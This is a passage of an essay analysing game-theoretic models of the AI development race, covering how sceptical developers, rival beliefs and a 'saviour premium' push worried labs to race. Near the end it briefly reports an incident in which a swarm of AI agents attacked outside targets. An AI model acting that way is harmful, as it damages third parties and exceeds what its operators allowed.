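The worried developer's promise to pay is also hard to trust, because it could stop paying once the sceptic had fallen too far behind to matter. A rival that would have held back anyway also has a reason to pose as a sceptic and collect the money. If the deal collapses, the recipient can use the money or computing power it received to race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner.

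Competition law is another obstacle, because it exists partly to stop companies from paying rivals to stay out of a market. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *FTC v. Actavis*, that a drug company's payment to a would-be competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug can violate antitrust law. An AI developer that paid another to delay a model would be doing something similar, whatever its motives. A government could avoid this problem by exempting the deal or making the payments itself.

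The hardest problem may be turning these payoffs into money. Each figure is a multiple of what winning is worth to that developer, and the two developers may value winning very differently. If winning is worth $1 trillion to the sceptic, it would want more than $900 billion to keep holding back. The worried developer's gain of 1.6 consists of 1.8 from a lower risk of disaster minus 0.2 in expected winnings it gives up, so the gain provides no income to pay the sceptic. An investor who shares the sceptic's estimate of the risk would probably not lend the money to a company that had abandoned its main product and wanted to pay a competitor.

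### Do other assumptions change the result?

Developers can also split this way when they agree about p. Suppose both put it at 5%, but one thinks disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good and the other thinks it is 29 times as bad. The second developer's threshold falls to 1/30, or about 3.3%, so it would hold back if its rival did, while the first would race. Companies could easily differ in this way. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

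Developers who value winning differently can end up in the same position as developers who disagree about p. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1 to a developer that puts p at 20%, its threshold rises to 25%, and racing alone is worth 0.6 to it. It is as worried as before, but it now plays the game like the sceptic that puts p at 5%. The remedy is different, because evidence about the danger, such as a safety evaluation, can change a developer's estimate of p but can't establish how much it should value winning.

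The conclusion that a worried developer will race if its rival does is more fragile. In the simple model, a developer that holds back while its rival races is certain to lose. Roussel and colleagues allow a state that pauses to win anyway, and they use the term Subversion for a situation in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, there is little doubt that the technology is achievable, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. Under their formulas, the leader still wins 62% of the time if it pauses and the other side races. If disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing.

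In that example, the states differ in capability but agree about the damage. Each state has its own threshold in the formulas, so different beliefs about the damage can produce the same outcome between equally capable states. If one state thinks disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the other thinks it is only equally bad, the first pauses and the second races, whatever the other does. If the first state instead thinks disaster is five times as bad, both race, as in the simple model.

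In the Harmony game from the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the loser's system can also cause a disaster, so a sufficiently worried developer holds back whatever its rival does. A developer that sees a 20% chance of disaster from one system does so if the chance of disaster when both race is more than about 26%. The chance is above that threshold if the two systems' risks are independent.

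If the worried developer is so worried that it would never race, the sceptic at 5% races alone. Joining a race is still worth more to the sceptic than holding back (−0.65 instead of −0.93), and it now knows that its rival won't race. The sceptic gets 0.50, its best outcome, and the worried developer gets −2.20. The sceptic also loses the reason it had to ask for enforcement, which was to avoid the joint race that would have followed if the worried developer had raced in reply. The worried developer therefore loses its means of bargaining, at least with a rival below the threshold.

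### Does the perceived risk change how people behave?

Experimenters have used games played for real money to test how risk affects cooperation. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the best-known design, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six people each received €40, and in each of ten rounds each person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for climate protection. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

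This game has a risk threshold too. A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody contributes anything, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. Sharing the cost is therefore better than doing nothing only when the risk is above 50%. Of the ten groups at each level, none reached the target at 10%, one did at 50%, and five did at 90%. The failures at 90% are consistent with an assurance game, where a high risk makes cooperation worthwhile but players may still doubt that the others will contribute.

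All six players in a group faced the same stated risk, so the experiment is evidence about a shared p, not about a disagreement. Contributions are also added together in this game, so three people who give the maximum every round can reach €120 on their own. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment in which communication had no effect on genuine free riders but helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That advice does not apply to a race between two AI developers, because extra restraint by one cannot make up for the other's racing.

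*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the AI case. About 340 people played in pairs, each as a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step, while unsafe development moved it by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front won a prize of 100, but it could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development. Both players in a pair faced the same maximum, and a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk.

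The researchers had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and they found no difference in how often people chose unsafe development. People did so somewhat more often at 10%, a condition that the researchers added later. (One figure caption states the opposite, but the regressions and the discussion both support this reading.)

These results fit poorly with a theory of sharp thresholds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also presents an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Under strong selection, the model predicts 99.2% unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. It therefore predicts a large change in behaviour between 60% and 90%, but people behaved the same at both levels. The model resembles the human data only when its settings allow for a lot of noise.

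The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In a regression that also included the maximum risk and each player's position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This finding was exploratory and doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, but it fits the step in the 20% and 5% example where the worried developer races because its rival does.

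Pham and colleagues then had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results for five of the models show that they also differed in how they responded to the risk.

| Model | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
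|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose unsafe development steadily less often as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to having a threshold, choosing unsafe development in nearly every round at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Each figure in the table comes from only ten races, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the Gemini models and GPT-5-nano is too large to be due to chance.

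Prompts that described a company's executive as cautious or risk-seeking had an even larger effect. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' scores on a risk-attitude test taken before the game predicted almost nothing about their choices.

The language models are poor stand-ins for executives weighing the risk of catastrophe. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got only 17% of the expected-payoff questions right, and a risk threshold depends on the expected payoff.

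## Does the least worried developer set the pace for everyone?

A sceptic below the risk threshold can draw a worried rival into a race. But the United States alone has five main frontier developers, so it matters whether one sceptic can draw in a whole industry. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a contest in which a single player can draw in all the others.

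Each of N players develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses a restriction level x, where 0 is the tightest and higher values are looser. For AI, x could stand for how much a system may do on its own. There is a danger level somewhere on this scale, but nobody knows where. If any player's x reaches it, catastrophe hits everyone. F(x) is the probability that the danger level is at or below x, so the probability of catastrophe is F at the highest x any player chooses.

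If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser systems are stronger competitors. Player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. With α near 0 everyone has almost the same chance, and with a very large α the loosest system almost always wins. Catastrophe pays −1, losing pays 0 and winning pays π, which can differ between players. (The payoffs of the simple model used earlier correspond to a π of about 0.18.) A player's expected payoff is therefore

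(1 − F) × (chance of winning) × π − F.

Suppose one player is stricter than the loosest. If it loosens slightly, its chance of winning rises and the chance of catastrophe stays the same, because the loosest player's system still determines F. It will therefore keep loosening until it matches the loosest player. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player settles on one level instead of randomising, all players choose the same x, even if they value the prize differently.

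Many common levels could be stable. No player wants to be stricter than the others, so a level is stable if no player wants to be looser. Loosening raises both a player's chance of winning the prize and the risk, and this trade is most attractive to the player with the highest π. If that player doesn't want to loosen, nobody else does either, so whether a level is stable depends only on the most reckless player.

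Maximum looseness is always one of the equilibria, since a player that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that players in such games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and Polborn concentrates on that one. Even that equilibrium can be dangerous. With two players, a highest π of 0.1, an α of 3 and a risk that rises in proportion to x, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. Lowering the other player's π to 0.01 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.2 increases the chance to 12%. If α is 30 and the highest π is still 0.1, the chance is 42%, although the benefit of winning is only a tenth of the harm from catastrophe. A developer with no rivals would stay at a completely safe level, because it would win anyway.

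The least worried developer sets the pace only because developers gain from being ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a case in which none could get ahead. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real open-source releases don't meet this condition, because they come late and developers keep some research private.

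### From different values to different beliefs

Polborn's players agree about the danger but differ in how much they want to win. However, he introduces the model with a historical example in which people disagreed about the danger. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, while Hans Bethe was convinced that it could not. On the way to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at about 10%.

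Polborn does not analyse such a disagreement, but his argument extends to it. The matching step still works if all players have the same π but each has its own version of F. A worried player that is stricter than the loosest player gains by loosening to match it, because even by the worried player's own estimate, this adds no risk. Only a player that considered catastrophe certain would be indifferent.

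The common level now depends on the developer that sees the least danger in going further. Suppose again that π is 0.1, α is 3 and each of two developers thinks the risk rises in proportion to x. If both put the risk at 20% for a completely unrestricted system, they settle at a third of the maximum looseness, where each sees a 6.7% risk. If one of them instead puts the risk of an unrestricted system at 10%, both move to two-thirds of the maximum, where that developer still sees a 6.7% risk but the other sees 13.3%. If it puts the risk at 5%, its estimate never reaches 6.7%, so both go to the maximum. The more worried developer then accepts what it regards as a 20% risk, and its own estimate has no effect on the outcome.

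In this extension, the "least worried" developer is the one who sees the least danger in the next step, relative to the chance that everything has been safe so far. A fatalist might believe that there is a 60% chance that we have already passed the danger level, and that going further adds almost no risk. That developer would have the highest p in the industry and would also be its most reckless member. The overall probabilities that executives give in interviews don't measure the danger they see in the next step, so the executive with the lowest public figure does not necessarily set the pace.

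### One optimist is enough even without a race

If α is close to 0, Polborn's players have no reason to take risks. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group can act too readily even when there is nothing to win. In one of their examples, any one of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the other disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

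Their model assumes that every agent wants only the common good. Each one's estimate of the project's value equals the true value plus an independent random error, and each acts if its estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability q of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each agent independently has a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 23% with five agents and 40% with ten. If a project is harmful by one standard deviation of the error in agents' estimates, each agent has a 16% chance of judging it worthwhile, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one determines whether the project goes ahead, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. In auctions, this problem is called the winner's curse.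 *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other participants thought the item was worth less.

The 23% probably overstates the problem for AI developers, because they read the same research and see similar test results, so their errors are not independent. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of at least one being wrong would be 5%. The real figure for five developers with a 5% error rate is therefore between 5% and 23%.

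The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block a project. One developer's misjudgment can then stop a good agreement, just as it can lead to a dangerous technology being built when anybody can build it. If a pause needs signatures from all ten developers, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful, it fails about 40% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They could start by sharing their data and reasoning. If they still disagree, each could estimate the project's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of the group, much as a sensible bidder lowers its bid. In one version of the model, where true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent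 should act only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54 when two agents could act, and more than 1 when four could.

The last option is to keep one's opinion but defer to others on whether to act, for instance through a majority vote among everyone who could go ahead. If five agents each have a 5% error rate, a majority errs only about 0.1% of the time. Even letting one person chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, decide would help, because the group would then depend on one judgment instead of the most favourable of five. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

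The main objection is that many advances came from people who defied established norms. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, argues that the net effect of unilateral action has therefore been positive. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that nobody should leak them. They reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than harmful ones. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential to authority that the curse may have offset a worse bias. That is plausible for science before the Enlightenment, but it seems a weak defence of acting alone where a mistake could cause extinction, because the benefits of other unilateral acts could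 not make up for it.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have built up the capacity but didn't because they thought the project a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would exclude everyone who decided against founding an AI company because it seemed too dangerous, so the median voter would probably be less worried than the median expert. The other members may also have good reason to exclude a member that intends to vote but to ignore an unfavourable result.

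For developers in a race, though, the most serious limitation is that the principle is meant for agents who act for the common good. An executive with an unusually low p might accept that it is probably too low and still race, because deferring to the others would mean giving up the prize. The curse adds to the pressure that Polborn describes, but that pressure would exist without it.

### Can a sceptic who is behind do any harm?

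In Polborn's model, every player can immediately match the loosest system. He notes that if x is a costly investment, players who care much less about the prize may stay behind. Real developers fall behind for other reasons too, such as a shortage of chips or talent. A sceptic that cannot yet build the most dangerous system might seem harmless.

Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is well suited to testing this because disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is above a safety threshold set by safety research. The threshold, which could also stand for the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' maximum. Above it, the hazard rate of disaster (the chance per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet) can rise as the firm gets further ahead. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink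 with its rival's.

In one of their examples, the threshold moves at half the maximum speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by 1. If a firm slows to the speed of safety research on its own, it gives up half of the 2, so slowing costs it 1. If the rival slows as well, the firm gets back half of the 1 it was losing to the rival, and the net cost is only 0.5. These two costs set the boundaries mentioned earlier, at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1:

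| Hazard rate | Stable outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Even joint slowing costs more than the danger it avoids |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Slowing is worthwhile if the rival slows too |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing even against a rival that races |

(When the hazard varies with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.)

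The pacing equilibrium does not require the firms to start level. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader, if it is on the threshold and not too far ahead, moves only as fast as safety research. Once they are level, both stay on the threshold. The leader expects the other firm to race while it is behind, and this racing is compatible with restraint.

The leader also expects the follower to then slow down. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.1, racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader. Waiting is worth about 0.370 if the follower then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing.

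Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms face the same hazard and know it. To extend the example to a disagreement, suppose the leader believes the hazard is 0.9 and the follower believes it is below 0.5. The follower will race past the leader as soon as it can. A leader that foresees this does better by racing now, so the follower's scepticism ends the leader's restraint while the follower is still behind and before its own system has added to the danger.

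With a lead of 0.1, the leader does better by waiting than by racing if there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will pace after catching up. With a lead of 0.2, the required chance rises to 48%, and with a lead of 0.3, waiting is worse than racing even if the follower is certain to pace. A sceptical follower is therefore no more reassuring when it is far behind, because the leader would have to give up more growth before benefiting from any cooperation.

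This follows because a firm that puts the hazard between 0.5 and 1 slows down only if its rival does too. At a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, a firm with these profits would race even if it had no competitor, because slowing down costs it 1. A sceptical rival won't agree to slow down, so the firm races as well.

If the leader instead believes the hazard is above 1, it will hold back whatever the follower does. This restraint lasts until the sceptic draws level, which leaves time to persuade the sceptic or pass a law. The sceptic then pushes beyond the safety threshold. The worried firm has reason to follow, because a firm that is behind adds nothing to the hazard by speeding up, just as a stricter player in Polborn's contest adds nothing by loosening. So a lagging sceptic sets the pace for a moderately worried leader immediately, but for a very worried leader only once it catches up.

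A follower that believes the hazard is 0.6 causes neither problem. It is less worried than a leader that believes the hazard is 0.9, but both beliefs are in the range where pacing can hold if each developer can see what the other is doing.

### Hidden progress and suspected sceptics

That condition is hard to meet, because companies use new models internally before they release them. A longer lag before deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, as the case of two mismatched developers showed. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, developers can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. By their formula, the maximum is about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 for a constant hazard of 0.6. If the hazard is above 1, developers can sustain pacing at any lag.

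If one firm is at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, the firm at 0.6 would be tempted to cheat at a much shorter lag. The lag must therefore be short enough to keep the less worried firm from cheating, about a seventh of what two firms at 0.9 could tolerate. So a moderately sceptical developer determines how much transparency everyone needs, even if it is quite willing to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from the research organisation METR.

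Firms may race to disaster merely because each suspects that the other is a sceptic. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a rational firm with a very low p could behave the same way. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

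Better monitoring can backfire when firms trust each other moderately. A firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it may prefer not to stop first. If both firms reason this way, stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. Partial transparency is therefore not always better than less transparency, although *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can slow down and speed up again, suggests that shorter detection lags help.

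### Are two rivals worse than ten?

In Polborn's model, a crowded industry is less dangerous than a duopoly when the most eager player's π is at most 1, meaning that it values winning no more than it fears catastrophe. We would expect the opposite if the least worried developer set the pace. Catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills, but as the number of players grows, slightly loosening safety is less likely to decide who wins, so players gain less from recklessness.

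Polborn derives a formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium, but the formula only ensures that no player would gain by loosening slightly. When there are many rivals, a player can still gain by loosening a lot. With ten players and α = 3, the formula gives a 2.6% risk. A player who then doubled its x would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47% and the risk to only 5.2%, which is a net gain for that player at π = 0.1. The higher figures in the table come from ruling out gains from large changes as well.

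| Number of players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, large jumps ruled out | α = 30, formula | α = 30, large jumps ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two players are still the worst case in these examples, but when an advantage is decisive, having ten players instead of two helps much less than the formula implies.

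The comparison also holds the most reckless player fixed, but a new entrant may be more reckless than anyone already there. In the first example, adding a third player with a π of 0.1 lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%, but adding one with a π of 0.2 raises it to 11.1%. Similarly, the lowest of ten independent estimates of the risk will usually be lower than the lowest of two. For AI, the effect of more reckless or less worried entrants could easily outweigh the effect in Polborn's formula.

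In a model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, published in 2026, more firms make the race more dangerous, which is a different conclusion from the one Polborn reached a year earlier. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. In the 2025 model, firms did not divide resources this way, and restrictions only reduced their competitive strength. The newer assumption seems closer to AI development, where researchers and chips devoted to safety cannot work on capabilities at the same time.

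Competition thus does not lower the danger in the 2026 model. Giving each firm more resources can, but only in a market below a critical size, where firms still expect to benefit from achieving AGI. They then spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk, although AGI also arrives sooner. Above that size, extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda, another co-author, therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three co-authors work.

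The paper also gives cautious developers influence they lack in Polborn's contest. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. The least worried developer may still be the fastest, but its speed would depend partly on how fast the others move.

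How much this influence improves safety is uncertain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one laboratory adopts the pace that all should keep, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. Under other prize structures, the rivals may not slow at all. In both papers, a holdout does not necessarily cancel everyone else's restraint. This differs from the 2025 model, in which risk depends only on the system with the loosest safeguards.

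### Which holdouts would matter now?

A refusal to slow down matters most when the developer is at the frontier, or when the leaders expect it to catch up and keep going. Among frontier developers, Meta is the obvious candidate to refuse. Four days after the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slowdown, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg distanced himself from a coordinated approach and said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe.

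Meta signed the White House accord two weeks later. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so signing it was consistent with everything Zuckerberg had said. His position does not show that his p is low, since he may think that customers and liability make a joint slowdown unnecessary, or that a slowdown would entrench his rivals. His reason is less important to the other laboratories if they believe that Meta would keep going after they slowed. But it affects what could change Meta's mind, because a company that objects to the form of an agreement might accept a different one.

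The Chinese developers are some months behind, so they correspond to the followers in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Nobody outside these companies knows whether they would slow down after reaching the frontier. If the analogy holds, a short lead helps cooperation, because American developers would give up little by waiting and would need only modest confidence that the Chinese companies would then join them. Without that confidence, moderately worried American developers would race now, whatever the Chinese companies intended to do after catching up.

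The most outspoken sceptics have less direct influence. LeCun's company is not one of the main frontier developers, so his estimate of the risk would affect the pace only if the company became one or if he persuaded the developers that are. Huang's Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race instead of competing in it. His low estimate could still make a slowdown harder to maintain if it made him more willing to supply a developer that had refused to join.

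## Why do some of the most worried developers race?

Developers can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whose AI would be safer. Suppose two evenly matched companies each see a 20% chance of catastrophe if they build the first very advanced system, and 40% if the other does. Both put the overall risk at 30%, but each has a reason to build it first, and that reason becomes stronger the more harm a catastrophe would do.

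Developers who think the risk is high don't always hold back. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist partly because some people thought AI was dangerous and didn't want to leave it to the companies already building it.

### How a shared disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment I. With probability π its system is safe and it collects a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side D, including the follower, which built nothing. (Here π is the chance of a safe outcome, not the value of winning as in Polborn's model, and D is a positive number.) If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

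- Leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a developer subtracts one from the other, leaving πV − I. The developer deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. With an investment of 1 and a π of 0.8, the trigger is 1.25, however bad the disaster would be. V tends to grow as the technology improves, so a lower trigger means earlier deployment.

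The same cancellation occurs in the simple model once the rival is racing. Tan calculates that if D is 5, leading is worth more than zero only when V is above 2.5. When V is between 1.25 and 2.5, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At V = 2, for example, leading is worth −0.4 and following is worth −1. The region widens as D grows, because a worse disaster raises the break-even value of V but not the value at which the developer starts to deploy.

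Under nuclear deterrence, if both sides can retaliate, a side keeps the peace by not striking first, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. Waiting doesn't give the follower in an AI race the same protection.

### The saviour premium

The cancellation depends on both systems being equally safe. If a developer believes that its own system has a better chance of being safe than its rival's, D comes back into the comparison, but as a reason to hurry. Leading is now worth more than following by

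π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm that the developer expects to prevent by deploying before a more dangerous rival does. The trigger falls to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

With an investment of 1, a π_self of 0.8 and a π_rival of 0.6, the trigger is 1.25 without the premium. With the premium, it falls to 0.75 at D = 2 and to 0 at D = 5, where the developer would deploy first even if there were no prize. The table also includes two cases calculated from the same formulas, one for a developer that thinks its own system is less safe (0.6 against 0.8) and one for the value at which a developer with a π of 0.8 breaks even.

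| Cost of disaster (D) | Trigger if both are equally safe (0.8) | Trigger if it thinks it is safer | Trigger if it thinks it is less safe | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.50 |

The premium depends only on the difference between the two chances. A developer that gives its own system a 30% chance of being safe and its rival's a 10% chance has the same premium as one that puts them at 80% and 60%. The first developer expects its own system to cause a catastrophe, but it can still feel obliged to finish before its rival.

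The fourth column shows that the same reasoning would restrain a developer that accepted that it was the less safe one. If both developers agreed about who was safer, one would hurry and the other would wait, which might be a good result. Problems arise when each believes that it is the safer one, because at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose each system's true chance of being safe is 70%, but each developer believes the chance is 80% for its own system and 60% for the other's. At D = 5, both are ready to deploy at any value of V. If they knew the true chances, neither would deploy if V were below 1.43.

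People who think they could build AI more safely than the existing companies are more likely to start their own, so founders as a group probably overrate how safely they can build it. Tan notes that a developer's belief that it is safer could also be accurate, if it has invested more in safety research.

Two developers can also both be right by their own standards if they mean different things by "safe". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. One developer may worry about a system that escapes human control, and another about a system that obeys the wrong people. Test results can't settle their disagreement if it is about whose values should prevail.

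### When the argument fails

Tan assumes that a race is already under way, so the rival will certainly deploy if the developer doesn't. He gives this as the reason his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues at RAND, who model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint is stable if the shared loss is large enough.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy if the developer waits. Suppose instead that the rival then deploys with probability c, and that both get 0 if nobody deploys. With the same numbers and D = 5, leading is worth 0.8V − 2 and waiting is worth −2c, so the trigger is (2 − 2c)/0.8. The trigger is 0 if the rival is certain to deploy, back at 1.25 if the chance is 50%, and 2.5, the break-even value, if the rival would never deploy. A developer that thinks it is much safer than its rival therefore still has reason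 to wait if it has real doubts that the rival will deploy.

In the simple model, too, a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's plays a different game but still wants an agreement. A developer that puts the risk at 17.5% for both systems is in an assurance game, since racing alone is worth −0.75 to it. If it puts the risk at 5% for its own system and 30% for its rival's, the average is still 17.5%, but racing alone is now worth 0.50, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma, like the 5% sceptic. A joint race is still worth about −1.28 to it, so it would gladly sign an enforceable treaty. Given these payoffs, its best course is to call for joint restraint but refuse to hold back alone, even though this can look like hypocrisy.

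The other strong assumption is that the winner takes all. This suits Tan's players, states competing for dominance, better than it suits companies, because the loser of a commercial race can usually go on selling something. If the follower keeps a quarter of the prize, the trigger for two equally safe developers doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, and with an even split no prize is large enough to make leading worthwhile. Sharing the prize does much less to deter a developer motivated by the saviour premium. At D = 5, the developer that believes in 0.8 against 0.6 would still deploy at any positive V under an even split, because the harm it expects to prevent covers its investment.

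Hurrying can also eliminate the premium. In the model, π rises with the time τ spent on safety research, with diminishing returns, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how quickly the developer learns. If two developers learn at the same rate, reaching 0.8 takes about 1.76 times as long as reaching 0.6. A developer at 0.8 that cut its research time by 43% to beat a rival at 0.6 would end up at 0.6 too, losing the safety advantage that justified hurrying. People seem to feel this pressure most when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the players' choices depended partly on whether they were ahead or behind.

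Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shocks the world, won't stop the race and will speed up a developer that considers itself the safer one. This follows if the accident changes only the estimate of D. But an accident is also evidence about π, so its effect depends on whose system people think it discredits. At D = 5, if it convinces a developer that neither system is better than 0.6, the trigger rises from 0 to 1.67. If it lowers only the rival's π, the developer has even more reason to hurry. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, Amodei (2026) treated the incident as reflecting on every frontier company, including his own. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure, that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if it had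 happened to them.

### What the founders said

Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as examples of what he calls benevolent preemption. The description fits the record of two of the companies well, but that of the third only partly.

OpenAI was founded as a response to Google. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's reasoning meets both of Tan's conditions, because he expected the race to happen anyway and didn't want the leading rival to win it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other evidence from the case shows the two men agreeing to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Musk testified that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google's co-founder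 Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of a potentially sentient AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

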